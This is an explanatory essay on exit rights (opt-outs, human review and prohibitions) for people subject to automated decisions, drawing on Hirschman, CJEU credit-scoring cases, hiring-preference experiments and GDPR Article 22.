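# Exit Rights for People Subject to Decisions by AI Systems

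## What an exit right is

An exit right is a legal or contractual entitlement to escape an AI decision by leaving, by opting out in advance, or by having a human decide instead. It belongs to the decision subject, the person the system decides about, who is often not its customer or user. Lenders, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use such systems. European law has the best-known version, but the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* also finds versions in US state consumer laws and in China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

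A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her too poor a risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) recounts her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic behind its assessment. The firm went to court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It still told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK challenged the City's decision in a Viennese court, which noticed that the information the firm had sent her, including her score, showed very good credit standing, while its actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

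In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that CK was entitled to an explanation of how the firm had actually used her data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm would not be enough. But CK's claim throughout was for information, and winning it would not by itself have got her the contract she had been refused.

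### Four things called exit

She could have gone to another operator. This is exit in the everyday sense of ending a relationship or giving up on starting one, and it needs nobody's permission. Its value depends on her outside option, the best alternative open to a person who leaves. If the other operator bought its assessments from the same firm, it might well have given her the same score.

Before the operator ran its check, CK could have asked for a member of staff to decide. This kind of request is an advance opt-out. It would have let her avoid the automated decision while still dealing with the operator. But she would have had to know beforehand that the decision would be automated, and to guess that it would be worse for her than a clerk's.

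After the refusal, she could have asked for human review, in which a person with the power to change the result reconsiders the case. Review requires less foresight, since people need to ask for it only after they get a bad result. But the reviewer starts from a file that the machine has already marked as a rejection.

A legislature could instead have barred operators from using automated credit assessments for small contracts. CK would then have had nothing to request. Such a rule protects people who would never have thought to ask, but it also denies automated assessment to applicants who would have done better with it.

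*The right to human decision* treats contesting, opting out and excluding machines as forms of one right, and lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that lawyers have disputed whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to object or forbids certain automated decisions outright. The form of the right affects when an organization needs staff. An opt-out requires them to be ready before the machine runs, review requires them afterwards, and a prohibition requires them for every case.

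### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms exit, voice and loyalty come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book dealt with how firms, organisations and states respond when their performance declines. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) defines exit as customers ceasing to buy or members leaving, and voice as their telling management or another authority that they are dissatisfied. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people less likely to leave and more willing to speak up. Management learns little from loyalty alone, because it can't easily tell a contented customer from a patient one, but loyalty can keep an unhappy customer around long enough to complain.

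When people leave a service, its managers see a fall in sales or retention (the share of people who remain from one period to the next) and have to work out why. A complaint can tell them the reason. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) contrasted the "rich and detailed" information in voice with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Exit can also go unnoticed. If dissatisfied customers circulate among several equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and none of them learns that anything is wrong.

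Hirschman thought voice mattered most where suppliers do not yet know how to do the job well. The article's example is day care for small children, where parents struggle to judge quality and there are no clear standards, so the task is to educate the provider as much as to protect the buyer. A lender that scores people with almost no borrowing history is in a similar position. It could use an applicant's explanation of why the score is wrong, which it does not get when the applicant leaves silently.

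Easy exit can reduce the use of voice. Complaining takes time and effort, sometimes money, and works only if someone listens, whereas switching to a ready alternative may be almost effortless. The 1970 book warned in particular that the customers who care most about quality leave first, and they are the ones who would have complained most effectively. It described a "lazy monopolist" who benefits from a small escape route for the most demanding customers, because the rest make less trouble. An advance opt-out could have the same effect. If mainly confident, well-informed applicants use it, the AI system will still decide everyone else's cases, with fewer people around who are likely to spot its mistakes.

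Exit can also strengthen voice. A credible threat to leave can make a complaint harder to ignore, and *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) gives the boycott as a case where exit and voice strengthen each other. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to this literature, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but less so when leaving is possible but difficult. If that is right, an exit that only some people can realistically use may harm voice more than a complete exit or none. Hirschman later admitted that he had too readily assumed people could leave without loss.

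Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, class the opt-out as exit and the appeal to a human as voice. Classing the appeal as voice seems right, because a person who asks for review stays, tells the organisation that it has made a mistake, and tries to get the decision changed. The opt-out is a more limited exit than Hirschman's, since the applicant leaves the procedure and not the firm, but in both cases the person leaves without giving a reason. A prohibition is neither exit nor voice, at least for the individual it protects, though somebody must have used political voice to obtain it.

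Frey and Schneider distinguish affective voice, which expresses and persuades, from effective voice, which binds the organisation through a transparent process. A complaints form that nobody has to act on gives only affective voice. Review by someone who can reverse the AI system's decision comes much closer to effective voice, which is why the definition includes the power to reverse.

People may value exit rights partly for their own sake, and not only because machines make mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,919 job seekers in the United States, each of whom made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal or an independent bias audit. Adding an appeal raised the probability that a respondent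 chose a system by about 16 percentage points, and adding an opt-out raised it by about 13. If respondents had valued these rights only as a cure for errors, these effects should have grown with the error rate, but they did not grow appreciably. However, the choices were hypothetical, and respondents were not told how often an appeal would succeed.

### The decision subject in four settings

Hirschman's typical customer can withdraw their business, but a rejected applicant often has nothing to withdraw because the organisation has already declined to deal with them. How much a departure matters, and who notices it, varies considerably between settings.

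A person applying for credit usually faces two organisations, the lender and a credit agency. The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) arose when a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners made the decisions. The German court that referred the case recognised that the agency would then owe her no fuller explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not have the information. OQ could leave the lender, but she could not withdraw her business from SCHUFA because she had never been its customer.

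A welfare claimant typically deals with one agency, and no competitor pays the same benefit, so leaving means going without the money. A claimant who gives up also reduces the agency's spending, and a budget officer could read the fall in claims as a success. Huq describes state bodies using machine-learning tools to allocate both "goods and coercion", and a shop's customers face no equivalent of the coercion. People subject to these decisions therefore have to rely mostly on voice, through appeals, courts and elected representatives.

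Job applicants can apply elsewhere, and most do, but an employer with many applications hardly notices the loss of one. Employers know that their filters make mistakes. In a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany that Wang and colleagues cite, 88% agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their résumés do not match the job description exactly. But the employer never meets these candidates, so it sees little of what it loses by rejecting them. Unlike applicants, employees can withdraw their labour if software allocates shifts or recommends dismissals, but they lose wages by doing so.

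On platforms, the paying customers may be advertisers rather than users. Frey and Schneider point out that a user who quits one community in disgust can benefit the company, which adds the departure to its advertising profile of that user. Users can leave a group with one click, but leaving the platform can mean losing contacts, an audience or a livelihood. People may therefore stay even when they are badly served, which is called lock-in. A user whose account the platform has suspended has the opposite problem of wanting to get back in. Voice is easy and common online, but it is mostly affective, meaning that it expresses feelings without the power to change decisions. There are exceptions, as when Reddit moderators acted together and forced out the company's chief executive.

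### When a person signs the machine's recommendation

All of this assumes that people can tell when a decision is automated. Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, meaning those an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement. Many organisations instead have an employee approve a score or recommendation produced by software. The employee's signature formally makes the decision a human one, but whether a human decided in practice depends on what the employee does with the recommendation.

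The SCHUFA dispute depended on this point. The lender made the final decision, but according to the referring court, the score normally determined whether and how a lender would contract with the applicant. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the European judges relied heavily on this factual account, in which lenders drew "strongly" on the scores and an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". On those facts, the judges treated the score itself as the decision. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* cites research showing that the people who operate such tools sometimes choose not to use them. A human then makes the decision, even if it looks automated on an organisation chart.

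A hiring process can give some applicants a human decision and others a machine decision. In one version in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an AI screens applicants and a human then decides among those who pass. The AI rejects the rest, possibly without anyone having looked at their applications. Respondents still liked this arrangement almost as much as one in which the AI only made suggestions. Compared with an AI deciding alone, AI screening raised the probability that respondents chose a process by about 26 percentage points, and AI suggestions raised it by about 29. The words "a human decides" may reassure applicants about a stage that many of them will never reach, so anyone drafting an exit right would do better to ask who decided on the rejections.

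### A hypothetical lender

We use the same hypothetical lender throughout to show with numbers how differently the forms of exit work. The lender receives 10,000 applications a month, 6,000 of them from creditworthy people. Its system rejects 10% of those 6,000, or 600. Each of these is a wrongful rejection, because the applicant met the standard the system was meant to apply. The system also rightly rejects 2,400 of the other 4,000 applicants.

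| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Creditworthy | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Not creditworthy | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The overall error rate is 10%, the lowest that Wang and colleagues presented to their job seekers, but among the 3,000 rejected applicants it is 20%, because 600 of them should have had the loan. An advance opt-out is open to all 10,000 applicants, most of whom the machine would have approved anyway. Human review is for at most the 3,000 who were rejected, and the reviewer has to find the 600 without also approving the other 2,400. A ban on machine decisions would require staff to decide every application.

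If the rejected applicants go elsewhere, the lender sees 3,000 people leave and cannot tell the two groups apart. It will eventually find out about many of the 1,600 poor risks it approved, because some of them will stop paying. The 600 rejected applicants who would have repaid cannot show this, because they never borrow from the lender.

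## Deciding which decisions should carry an exit right

The obvious reason for an exit right is that a second look would get loans for some of the 600 creditworthy applicants whom the lender turned away. It is less clear that a second look would leave applicants as a whole better off, or that the same right should cover a mortgage, a suspended benefit and the order of posts in a feed. Supporters defend exit rights as a way to correct errors, take account of individual circumstances, protect dignity and control power. These aims call for rather different rights, and a better machine could achieve some of them.

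### The case for a right

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, missed out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check using data from the web wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the error until one person took the trouble to look into it. Huq, who takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, considers it perhaps the most powerful illustration of why people want a human decision. Taylor presumably had the facts to settle her case but needed somebody to give them to. Her challenge could also have helped others. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a dispute over one decision can uncover a systemic error and save money in the long run.

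A model can also make a wrong decision about someone whose data are all correct. Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that developers train and assess models on average performance, which doesn't guarantee accuracy for a particular person. Someone may be an exception because people like them are rare in the training data, because the model is too simple, because conditions have changed since training, or because the inputs leave out the decisive fact. For instance, a university department that admits graduate students based only on their degree subject and grades will overlook an applicant who learned computing at work.

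More information reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from events that nobody can yet know about, such as whether a borrower will lose her job next year. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of a rule that would confine newborn babies for life if it predicted that they would commit murder. However much information the rule used about a baby, whether the baby would grow up to commit murder would depend too much on things that had not happened yet.

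Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits the person in front of it. It must first take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and take more care when more harm is at stake. The person does not have to prove that the machine made a mistake. This protects loan applicants, because a rejected applicant can never show that she would have repaid. The same standard would have helped Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. They object that this put an enormous burden of proof on Loomis.

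An automated system could satisfy their right without human involvement if it handled uncertainty properly and declined to impose serious harm when unsure. Part of their argument is now out of date. In 2022 they wrote that most models have fixed inputs and cannot consider a new kind of fact, as a judge can on learning that a defendant has dependents. Language models can now read an applicant's letter about an illness and take it into account. If applicants still have no way to give the system such facts, it is usually because the organisation chose not to provide one.

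Arguments from dignity are harder to define precisely. Cen and Raghavan rely on recognition, meaning respect for what is particular about each person, which requires proper deliberation but not a favourable result. Huq is wary of the word "dignity", noting that a 2011 survey found the US Supreme Court using it in five senses. Huq also doubts that people feel more respected when a human makes the decision. An official who ranks claimants in a few minutes may dislike or humiliate them, and some people on benefits might well prefer an interface that does not judge them. That is a good reason to make the human decision optional, but not to withhold it from people who want it.

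Automation can also increase an agency's power over people. Once a decision is automated, each further one costs the agency very little, so it may suspend more payments or investigate more people. A duty to supply a human on request makes those decisions more expensive. Huq accepts that rights create this kind of friction but doubts that individuals pursuing separate cases can correct the imbalance of power between themselves and a state or a large company. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose combining regulation of whole systems, on which American proposals had concentrated, with an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They base this right on the tradition of due process.

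Kaminski and Urban also describe two choices in drafting such a right. The law can set precise rules, such as a reply within 30 days, or looser standards, such as a reply within a reasonable time. It can guarantee only a procedure, or also give the person substantive grounds on which to win.

### Objections and replies

Huq's main objection is that a machine will often make fewer mistakes than a person where both can perform the same task, and a human who can overrule it may add more errors than they remove. Huq borrows the term "undue process" for safeguards of this kind. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that legislators insist more strongly on a human as the stakes rise, given the evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

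The objection becomes more serious if the people asking for review include those Huq calls "Elizabeth Taylors", whom he imagines appealing even though the machine rightly refused them, alongside the Catherine Taylors. Suppose all 3,000 applicants rejected by the hypothetical lender ask for review. Of these, 600 are creditworthy and 2,400 are not, so review reduces total errors only if the reviewer reverses wrongful rejections at more than four times the rate of rightful ones. A reviewer who approves half of the 600 and a tenth of the 2,400 corrects 300 errors and makes 240 new ones. If the same reviewer approves 15% of the 2,400 instead, the new errors rise to 360, and the lender would have made fewer errors without the review.

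The figures improve if creditworthy people appeal more readily. If 40% of them appeal and only 10% of the others do, the reviewer sees 240 of each and only has to do better than chance. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals, which would leave the mix close to four to one. The lender could check this by tracking whether the loans it grants on review are repaid. It would probably also consider a default worse than a lost customer, while a rejected applicant would rank them the other way round.

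Solove and Matsumi reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that the case for replacing flawed humans neglects the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. Cox (2026) describes a dispute between "humanists", who defend a right to a human decision partly because people deserve an explanation, and "machinists", who say that such principles support only a right to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Human judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, which Cox gives as a reason to doubt the humanists' argument from explanation.

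A more modest reply seems stronger, namely that a machine's better average accuracy is a poor guide to the cases in which its file is wrong. Whoever looked into Catherine Taylor's result needed only better information than the software had, not better judgement. This suggests that where machines predict well, review should be limited to cases in which the person subject to the decision can correct the record or add to it.

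Another way to narrow the right, which Huq considers, is to let only people who narrowly missed the cut-off appeal. That would save money, but it could exclude an applicant who scored far below the cut-off because their file contained a stranger's debts. Huq also argues that review is often pointless because the law fixes in advance which facts count, as a speed limit does. That argument holds against a plea for special treatment, but not against a claimant whose file wrongly puts their savings above the legal limit.

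Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's common performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) discusses Huq's case for better decisions, whether by humans or by machines. Huq's proposed right would benefit people who never appeal, which is an advantage over review. But a well-calibrated system would still wrongly reject some people. Huq responds that an error is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions. The comparison is awkward for Huq because people convicted of crimes can appeal.

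Cost and delay are the next difficulty. If each review takes 20 minutes, 3,000 reviews a month take 1,000 hours, which is the work of about seven full-time staff. Having people decide all 10,000 applications would take more than three times as many staff. The lender might recover the expense through higher interest or stop offering small loans. Applicants also care about delay. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

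Individual challenges may recover their cost, as Lawfare suggests, but only if the organisation records what they reveal and repairs the system. Cen and Raghavan address cost more directly by requiring only cursory consideration when little is at stake. They would also let an organisation defend its decision by showing that any change would have required significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person could then propose a cheaper alternative. Cost is therefore a reason to choose carefully which decisions carry the right, but not to reject the right altogether.

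Even where an exit right exists, the well informed may be its main users. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when elites receive human treatment while everyone else gets the automated version. Levesque's case studies include content moderation, where platforms make bulk guesses about most users and reserve human review for a select few, and legal services, where the well-off keep their human lawyers. The inequality comes from making people ask or pay. For the most serious decisions, the organisation can provide a human without waiting for a request, which makes confidence and education matter much less.

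Finally, critics say that nobody can tell a human decision from a machine's. People choose the training data, the inputs and the cut-off, so every automated decision involves human decisions, and *The right to human decision* predicts that hybrid decision-makers will blur the line further. Huq offers a workable answer by defining the right by its timing, so that a person must exercise judgement after the system has classified the particular applicant. This definition doesn't specify whether the reviewer reconsiders the merits or only checks the procedure, so a drafter must also give the reviewer the power to change the result.

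Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further than any of these critics, concluding that the European right has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency without relying only on a person in the loop, which is compatible with keeping a human for decisions where one demonstrably helps.

### What people choose

Huq suspects that the demand for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. The Regulatory Review also expects that public preferences may change. For now, the preference is widespread. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Wang and colleagues cite, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and roughly two in three said they would rather avoid employers that use it in hiring at all. But such a survey cannot show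 whether people object to the machine itself or just expect it to make mistakes.

Wang and colleagues separated these explanations with an experiment in which job seekers chose between imaginary hiring systems. They used a conjoint design, varying the features of each system independently so that they could estimate how much each one contributed to the choice. They posted their analysis plan before examining the data.

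| Change to the hiring system | Rise in probability of choice (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Fewer wrongful rejections (10% instead of 30%) | 28.5 |
| Human involvement instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Respondents valued putting a human into the decision about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. They valued the audit least. It examines results across many applicants and gives a rejected individual no way to contest the decision, so an employer that replaced its appeals process with an audit would be offering applicants something they value less.

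The opt-out was worth about the same at every error rate, which is hard to explain if people wanted it only as protection against mistakes. A qualified applicant faces a one in ten chance of wrongful rejection at the lowest error rate and three in ten at the highest. If the opt-out's value, which averaged 12.9 points, had risen in proportion, it would have been about 6 points at the lowest rate and 19 at the highest. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible, and the opt-out and the appeal both met a stricter limit of 3. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant increase, which could mean only that the sample was too small.

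The value respondents placed on accuracy supports the same conclusion. They valued each percentage point of error at roughly 1.4 points of choice. On that scale, an appeal that reversed every wrongful rejection would be worth about 14 points when the system errs 10% of the time and about 43 when it errs 30% of the time. Respondents gave the appeal around 16 points at either rate, so they cannot have valued it only for correcting errors. In older experiments that Wang and colleagues cite, people likewise judged a process fairer if they had a say, even when it came too late to affect the outcome.

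These results don't prove that respondents were thinking about dignity. They may have lost faith in appeals as errors increased, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Respondents weren't told how accurate the human reached by opting out would be, and some may have assumed that an employer with careless software also has careless recruiters. They also valued the opt-out equally whether or not a human was already involved, although it should add less when a human is going to decide anyway. Some may have counted each feature marked "Available" in a system's favour.

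The choices in the experiment were also hypothetical. Nobody lost a job or waited six weeks for an appeal, and respondents could not turn down both systems. The results therefore cannot show how many applicants would use an opt-out, or how much delay they would accept for it. They may not carry over to welfare, where a claimant has nowhere else to apply. A preference for human deciders is also not evidence that humans make better decisions.

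An earlier study, Bansak and Paulson's *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024), found a much weaker preference for humans. It asked about 9,000 people in the United States to compare decision-makers for either pretrial release or bank loans. Each profile showed how often the decision-maker's mistakes led to crimes or defaults, and how often it wrongly jailed people or refused them loans, with separate rates for white and minority people. When one option was a human and the other an algorithm, respondents were 7.6 percentage points more likely to pick the human for pretrial release and 4.3 points more likely for loans, although the two performed equally well on average.

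These figures aren't directly comparable with the 27 points in the hiring experiment, because many of the hiring pairs had a human in both systems or in neither. A 27-point effect implies that when only one system had a human, job seekers chose it about 77% of the time. The equivalent figures in Bansak and Paulson's study are 54% for pretrial release and 52% for loans. One likely reason for the gap is that their respondents were judging decisions about other people, whereas the job seekers were choosing how they themselves would be treated. The settings and the information provided also differed, so the comparison can't establish that this explains the gap.

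Bansak and Paulson also found that between 33% and 38% of respondents, depending on the setting, believed algorithms were both fairer and more effective in real life. These respondents chose the algorithm slightly more often than the human. Better performance could also offset the general preference for humans. Respondents were as likely to choose an algorithm as a human judge once the algorithm's crime rate was 8 points lower. These findings support a right that people can use or ignore rather than a ban on machine decisions, because a ban would override the sizeable minority who prefer the machine.

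Another experiment, *Artificial fairness?*, complicates the idea that people most want a human to decide when the decision is about them as individuals. Participants trusted police decisions made by humans more than those made with an algorithm, but almost all of the difference came from decisions about areas rather than individuals.

### A test for drafters

The arguments and the evidence support a right for some decisions and some people. Five considerations can help a drafter decide which:

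- Severity: what a person loses if the decision is wrong, including what they lose when the same mistake happens again and again.
- Reversibility: whether a later correction would put them back where they were. Back-payment of a benefit does not undo an eviction.
- Outside option: how good it really is, after discounting competitors that use the same model.
- Individual facts: how often the facts that matter are missing from the file, or too unusual for the system to weigh.
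- Relative accuracy: how humans compare with the machine on the cases that would actually reach them. The lender's system is wrong about 10% of all applicants but about 20% of those it rejects, so an overall comparison can mislead.

A person's need for a way out depends on how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and whether they can go elsewhere. A human decision-maker is more likely to provide that way out if the case depends on individual facts and humans judge such cases at least as accurately as the machine. If the harm is severe, hard to reverse and impossible to avoid by going elsewhere, a human should decide the case before any decision takes effect, even if the person doesn't ask. If the harm is serious but the person can recover from it or find an alternative, human review on request will usually be enough. An advance opt-out is worth adding where files are often incomplete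 and humans do at least as well as the machine. For slight harms, the regulator should focus on the system as a whole.

When the harm is severe and humans are clearly less accurate, it is sensible to split the task. A person checks the facts and hears anything missing from the file, and the machine then predicts again from the corrected record. The test still requires judgement, because there is no formula for how severe a harm must be to outweigh a good outside option. Here is one way to apply it to four common decisions.

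| | Loan refusal | Benefit suspension | CV screen | Content ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Moderate to high | High | Low once, high if repeated | Low for readers, sometimes high for creators |
| Reversibility | Usually good | Poor | Poor once the job has gone | Good for readers, mixed for creators |
| Outside option | Other lenders | None | Other employers | Varies by platform |
| Facts missing from the file | Sometimes | Often | Often | Rarely |
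| Humans compared with the machine | Probably worse on routine files | Better placed to check facts | Uncertain | Unable to work at this scale |

For the loan refusal, review on request is enough in most cases. The reviewer should be able to correct the data and consider one-off events, such as a missed payment during a hospital stay, but has little reason to question the prediction on an ordinary file. Applicants with almost no borrowing history should also have an advance opt-out, because the model has so little data about them. The case for review is stronger when the loan is for a home, or when every other lender buys the same score.

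A benefit suspension calls for the most protection. The claimant may need the money for rent and has no other agency to turn to, and an unanswered letter may have an innocent explanation that is not in the file. Cen and Raghavan add that if many agencies use the same faulty fraud model, it will refuse the same people repeatedly, and those refusals will shape the data developers use to train the next model. A caseworker should therefore confirm every suspension before the payment stops. To limit costs, the agency can let the software continue payments without a caseworker's review. It will sometimes pay an ineligible person for a few weeks longer, but that is easier to correct than an eviction.

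The CV screen is the hardest of the four. One rejection does limited damage, and an employer with thousands of applications can't give each a careful human reading. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* distinguishes not being selected, which it considers too minor to count as a significant effect, from an assessment that changes someone's standing and access to later opportunities. An employer's one-off screen is minor in this sense, but a vendor's score that follows an applicant from one employer to the next is not, so the applicant should be able to get a human to review it. For a one-off screen, the employer could offer an opt-out to applicants whose history does not fit the form, such as those returning from a long illness, and have recruiters read a random sample of the rejected CVs.

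A setting that shows posts in date order lets readers escape a content ranking they dislike, at almost no cost to the platform, so they don't need a human to redo the ranking. But if the platform marks a creator's or seller's account for demotion, the mark can cut their income for months, and they may never learn of it. The platform should tell them about the mark and let them ask for human review of it, though not of where each post appears.

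## Checking whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies

Before drafting a new exit right, a lawyer should check what the law already provides. In the European Union, the main provision to check is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Its test is narrower than the one just set out for drafters, because it depends on how badly the decision affects the person but not on whether they could go elsewhere or whether a human would judge the case better.

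According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. If any of these conditions is not met, Article 22 does not apply, however unfair the outcome, although the rest of the GDPR still governs the data. If all three are met, the controller (the organisation that determines why and how to process the data) needs one of three exceptions and must give the person certain safeguards.

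### The conditions

The GDPR does not define "decision", but each of the hypothetical lender's 3,000 rejections is plainly one. On the article's wording, its 7,000 approvals count too, because a loan agreement has legal effects. Identifying the decision is harder when several organisations contribute to one outcome. Typically, somebody collects data, a model turns them into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a result. A different firm may be responsible for each step.

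The word "solely" excludes far more cases. In its 2017 guidelines on Article 22, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, took the view that only meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the article. As Rijo explains, the article therefore still applies if a reviewer approves every score. The Working Party expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider all the relevant data.

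Suppose that two full-time employees sign all 10,000 of the lender's decisions each month, which gives them less than two minutes for each. That alone doesn't prove that they are rubber-stamping, because many files may be easy. But a regulator would want to know how often they depart from the score and what they look at when they do. If they reversed three results in a year, the lender would struggle to show that their involvement was meaningful.

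It is safest to check whether each decision was based solely on automated processing, rather than assessing the process as a whole. If a recruiter chooses among the applicants who pass an automated screen, the earlier rejections are still automated decisions.

Applicants can't see any of this. According to Rijo, most people discover an automated decision through the right of access in Article 15, which lets them ask what data an organisation holds about them and whether it makes such decisions. But a lender that considers its two employees' involvement meaningful will reply that it makes no such decisions. The applicant then usually needs a regulator or a court to obtain the figures.

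A decision has legal effects if it changes a person's rights or contractual status, for instance by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The Working Party suggested considering how strongly the decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. By these criteria, most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect.

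Of the four decisions compared earlier, the loan refusal and the benefit suspension clearly qualify. Whether the CV screen qualifies is debatable. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* treats a single failure to be selected as too minor to qualify, but the recruitment example in recital 71 has no such limit. An employer would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading. Ranking posts for a reader will rarely qualify, but demoting a creator's account might if the creator loses much of their income as a result.

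### Contract, law and consent

A controller that meets all the conditions can still automate the decision if it fits one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

| Exception | What the controller must show | Where the safeguards come from |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person | Article 22(3) |
| Law | EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests | The authorising law |
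| Explicit consent | The person expressly and freely agreed to an automated decision | Article 22(3) |

Lenders and employers will usually try the contract exception, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". The Working Party read that word strictly. Automation was not necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. It did accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to remove the clearly unsuitable ones. At 20 minutes a file, about 23 full-time employees could decide all of the hypothetical lender's applications. That would be expensive, perhaps ruinous for a lender of small sums, but possible, so the lender has a weak case on a strict reading.

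Explicit consent is often no easier to rely on than the other exceptions, because people must be free to refuse. Loan applicants have little freedom to refuse if the lender will not consider them without an automated decision. Job applicants and claimants are seldom in a position to refuse an employer or public agency, which makes consent even harder to rely on in those settings. A lender that relies on consent therefore needs another way to decide applications from people who decline, which in practice means having a member of staff decide. This is the closest Article 22 comes to letting people opt out in advance, and it applies only when the lender has chosen consent over the other exceptions.

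Public agencies mostly rely on legislation to authorise their automated decisions. Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that a law authorises, so a welfare claimant has to look in that law for the safeguards. In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, the CJEU held in 2023 that such a law must include at least the safeguards in Article 22(3), along with duties to use sound statistical methods and to reduce errors.

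The rule is stricter for data on health, ethnicity and other especially sensitive matters. A controller can base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

### What the safeguards require

Under Article 22(3), a person can obtain human intervention from the controller, state their point of view and contest the decision. These rights provide human review, not a way to opt out in advance. Other GDPR provisions make the request free and give the controller a month to respond, which it can extend by two months in complicated cases.

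In Kaminski and Urban's terms, the deadline is a precise rule, but "human intervention" is a loose standard, and Article 22 does not specify how thoroughly the human must reconsider the case. The right is also mainly procedural. OQ could contest her score, but the article does not list grounds on which she should win. A lender could hear her out, look again at the same figures and refuse her again. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether people who intervene correct the machine's mistakes.

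To contest a decision, a person also needs some idea of how the controller reached it. Articles 13 to 15 require the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to provide meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. These duties apply to decisions within Article 22, so a controller whose decisions fall outside the article is also exempt from these duties.

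### Prohibition or right

The old dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to object arose partly from its wording. The words "shall have the right" favour the second reading, and so does the article's place in the chapter on individual rights, directly after a right to object that people have to exercise. Its history gives some support to both readings. Rijo traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed human behaviour. The EU's 1995 data protection directive generalised this ban into an individual right.

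The structure of Article 22 fits a prohibition better than a right that people must invoke. An exception for explicit consent would have little purpose if people accepted automated decisions simply by failing to object. Oddly, people would also get less protection when the controller had a weaker justification. A person whose lender had a valid contract exception would have a right to human intervention under Article 22(3), but someone who had not objected, and to whose case no exception applied, would not.

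The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, and the CJEU agreed in the SCHUFA judgment, describing a prohibition in principle that no individual needs to invoke. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the hypothetical lender could run its system on all 10,000 applicants and provide staff only for those who objected, which would be 200 people if 2% did. Under a prohibition, the lender needs a valid exception for every applicant before the system runs, and a regulator can act even if nobody has objected. The prohibition most benefits people who never learn that the decision about them was automated.

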